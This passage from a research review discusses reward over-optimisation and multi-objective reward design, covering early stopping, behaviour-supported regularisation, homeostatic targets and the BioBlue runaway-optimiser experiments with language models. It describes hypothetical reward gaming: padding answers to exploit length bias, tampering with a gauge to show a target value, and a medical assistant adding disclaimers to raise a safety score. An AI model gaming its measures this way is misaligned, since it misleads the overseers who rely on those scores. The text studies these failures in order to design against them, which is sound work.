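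The theory concerns a single proxy, which can be a weighted sum of several measures. Suppose four equally important values correspond to reward vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. A proxy that sums two of them is 45° from the sum of all four, and one that sums three is 30° from it. Measuring a third value therefore lowers the stopping level from 0.71 to 0.5, so training can safely continue for longer.

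The early-stopping rule prevented every fall in the true reward in the simulations, but it also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the simulated world. Without the rule, the true reward fell in only 19.3% of the experiments, so stopping early could not help in the rest. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

The designer must know an upper bound on the angle. A bound that is too low can give a result as bad as having no rule, and one that is too high stops training earlier than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the amount of data behind a reward model. Even in small worlds, they had to approximate the ideal path, because the number of policies to consider grows exponentially with the number of situations. For a language model, every partly written answer is a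 different situation, which makes the frequencies much harder to estimate.

### Keeping to answers that the measures can judge

A designer can also limit the kinds of answers an agent gives instead of the score it can reach. This guards against extremal failures, which Wang and colleagues attribute to outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much less reliable a reward model is on answers unlike those in its training data. They trained a second model on that data to predict which tokens could come next, and called an answer unsupported if it contained any token that this model ruled out at that point. The reward model agreed with a stronger model's preferences on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers, but on only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported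 ones. Guessing would get 50%. The share of unsupported answers increased during RLHF training.

Dai and colleagues' method, BSPO, gives any unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. They criticise the constrained method of Moskovitz and colleagues for keeping the model close to its starting point, even where the reward model would still be reliable further away. They report that BSPO prevented over-optimisation better than the methods they compared it with, including the constrained method. However, they used a single reward model, so their experiments did not test how well the constrained method balances several.

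BSPO can't correct errors in the training data. If raters consistently preferred long answers, the data supports long answers, so the model can still raise its score by padding.

Yoshizawa and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to several objectives in molecular design, where a program searches for molecules with several desirable properties and a separate predictor estimates each property. Their method limits the search to molecules for which every predictor is reliable. Otherwise, the program could choose a molecule because one predictor had greatly overestimated a property.

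Predictors trained on different molecules may be reliable for few of the same candidates. If each of three predictors is reliable for 20% of candidates, and these sets are independent, all three are reliable for only 0.8%. The best molecule may well be outside this overlap, and sometimes there may be no overlap to search. The designer then has to accept less reliable predictions for at least one property, or collect more data.

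### Objectives with a right amount

For some objectives, too much is as bad as too little. Body temperature and blood sugar are examples, and biologists call the process of keeping them within a healthy range homeostasis. A designer can express such an objective as a penalty that grows with distance from a target.

Suppose an agent can spend up to 12 units on A and B. A weighted sum rewards every unit, so the agent puts all 12 on the objective with the higher weight. With the squared penalties −(A − 5)² − (B − 5)², it spends 5 on each and leaves 2 unspent. The table also shows the results for 8 units.

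| Rule | With 12 units (A, B) | With 8 units (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, A counts double | 12, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Squared penalties, equal weights | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Squared penalties, A counts double | 5, 5 | 4.33, 3.67 |

If the agent has enough resources to meet both targets, a mistake in the weights makes no difference. Otherwise, the agent splits the shortfall between them, because the penalty for one large shortfall is greater than the combined penalty for two small ones.

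A target also removes the agent's reason to inflate a score beyond it. But an agent that can tamper with a gauge may still make it show 5 when the true amount is 0. It may also gain in other ways, such as by reducing the variance of its results, as in the earlier example of the system meant to make 15 widgets.

### Language models on tasks with targets

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models respect targets when the rules and rewards are in the prompt. It used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 100 steps per attempt. At every step, the model received the current state and the full history of its actions and rewards, with a separate reward for each objective and no total. It then replied with how much to consume or harvest.

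In the homeostasis tasks, the model had to keep one or two quantities near a target while random changes raised or lowered them. Consuming one unit earned one point. When a quantity was more than 10 away from its target, the model lost ten points per step for every unit of that distance. In another task, the model divided up to ten units per step between two objectives. Additional units earned less as an objective's total grew, and the model lost points if the two totals became unequal.

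Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to manage. With two, they often behaved sensibly for dozens of steps, then kept raising one quantity far past its target and sometimes stopped correcting the other. In the harvesting task, they tended to put everything into one objective. The table shows examples of failed runs.

| Task | Model | What changed | State after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
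| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | From step 42, it kept raising B above its target | B was 227 too high |
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | From step 31, it raised B by growing amounts | B was 10,978 too high |
| Harvesting | Claude 3.5 Haiku | From step 11, it put all ten units into A | A had 1,076 and B had 154 |
| Harvesting, with a hint to balance | GPT-4o mini | From step 6, it put all ten units into B | A had 125 and B had 1,105 |

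These choices were poor even by the rewards the models could see. In the second run, GPT-4o mini consumed 325 units of B at step 99. This earned 325 points but incurred a penalty of about 110,000, because it left B far above its target. In the third run, Claude 3.5 Haiku's last ten units earned about 0.9 points on A and would have earned 6.3 on B. The imbalance lost it another 460 points at that step. The action with the best reward was also the one the designers wanted, so the models were not gaming the measures, and their failures are closer to neglect.

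Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report failure rates, because they wanted to identify types of failure rather than rank models. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta summarise the same experiments in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*. They argue that averages would hide the pattern, because failures began at different steps and a run that favoured one objective would cancel out a run that favoured another. This is a good reason to show individual runs, but it is still possible to count how many went wrong. Some runs succeeded until the end, and the hint about balance helped considerably. Models that began to fail usually did not recover.

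One proposed explanation is that the models fall back on maximising a single objective, perhaps because developers train them on weighted sums. Another is that they copy the pattern of their own recent actions. The second run in the table fits copying better. Its amounts grew by five at a time, from 15 to 20 to 25, with a few interruptions. The supply was unlimited, so an agent trying to maximise B could have asked for a million units at once. Running the tasks without the history would help separate the two explanations. The models didn't need the history to make good decisions, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose included it mainly to expose such weaknesses.

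The experiments show that stating a target in a prompt may not be enough to make a model respect it over many steps, at least for these two models. They don't test training with penalties for deviating from a target, because the models' parameters never changed.

### When the limits themselves are wrong

Like the threshold rule, a limit doesn't stop an agent from gaming the safety score. Suppose the medical assistant can raise that score by one point either by giving safer advice, which lowers helpfulness by 3 points, or by adding disclaimers, which lowers it by 0.5. The multiplier on safety starts at zero and rises until the safety score meets its minimum. Once the multiplier passes 0.5, the assistant adds enough disclaimers to meet the minimum, so the multiplier never reaches 3, the level at which safer advice would become worthwhile. With a fixed weight above 3, the assistant would have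 had reason to give safer advice as well as add disclaimers.

Upper limits have a related weakness. Designers measure a proxy point on particular models, and a model trained by a different method may reach the same score in a different way. If one model gets a METEOR score of 0.2 by writing well and another gets it by repeating likely phrases, the same limit suits only one of them. Designers therefore have to check the limits again whenever they change the model, the data or another reward.

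Some combinations of limits are also impossible to meet. If the agent with 12 units must spend at least 7 on A and 6 on B, the two shortfalls add up to at least one at every step, so the sum of the multipliers keeps rising until they outweigh the main objective, however important it is. Moskovitz and colleagues avoid this by capping the effect of each multiplier, but this can leave a limit unmet. Squared penalties around targets of 7 and 6 split the shortfall evenly, settling at 6.5 and 5.5. This compromise is reasonable if both targets are preferences, but not if one is the lowest dose that works and the other is a legal requirement.

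A multiplier that keeps rising can be a sign that the limits conflict. But it also keeps rising when the limits are achievable and the model has not yet learned to meet them.
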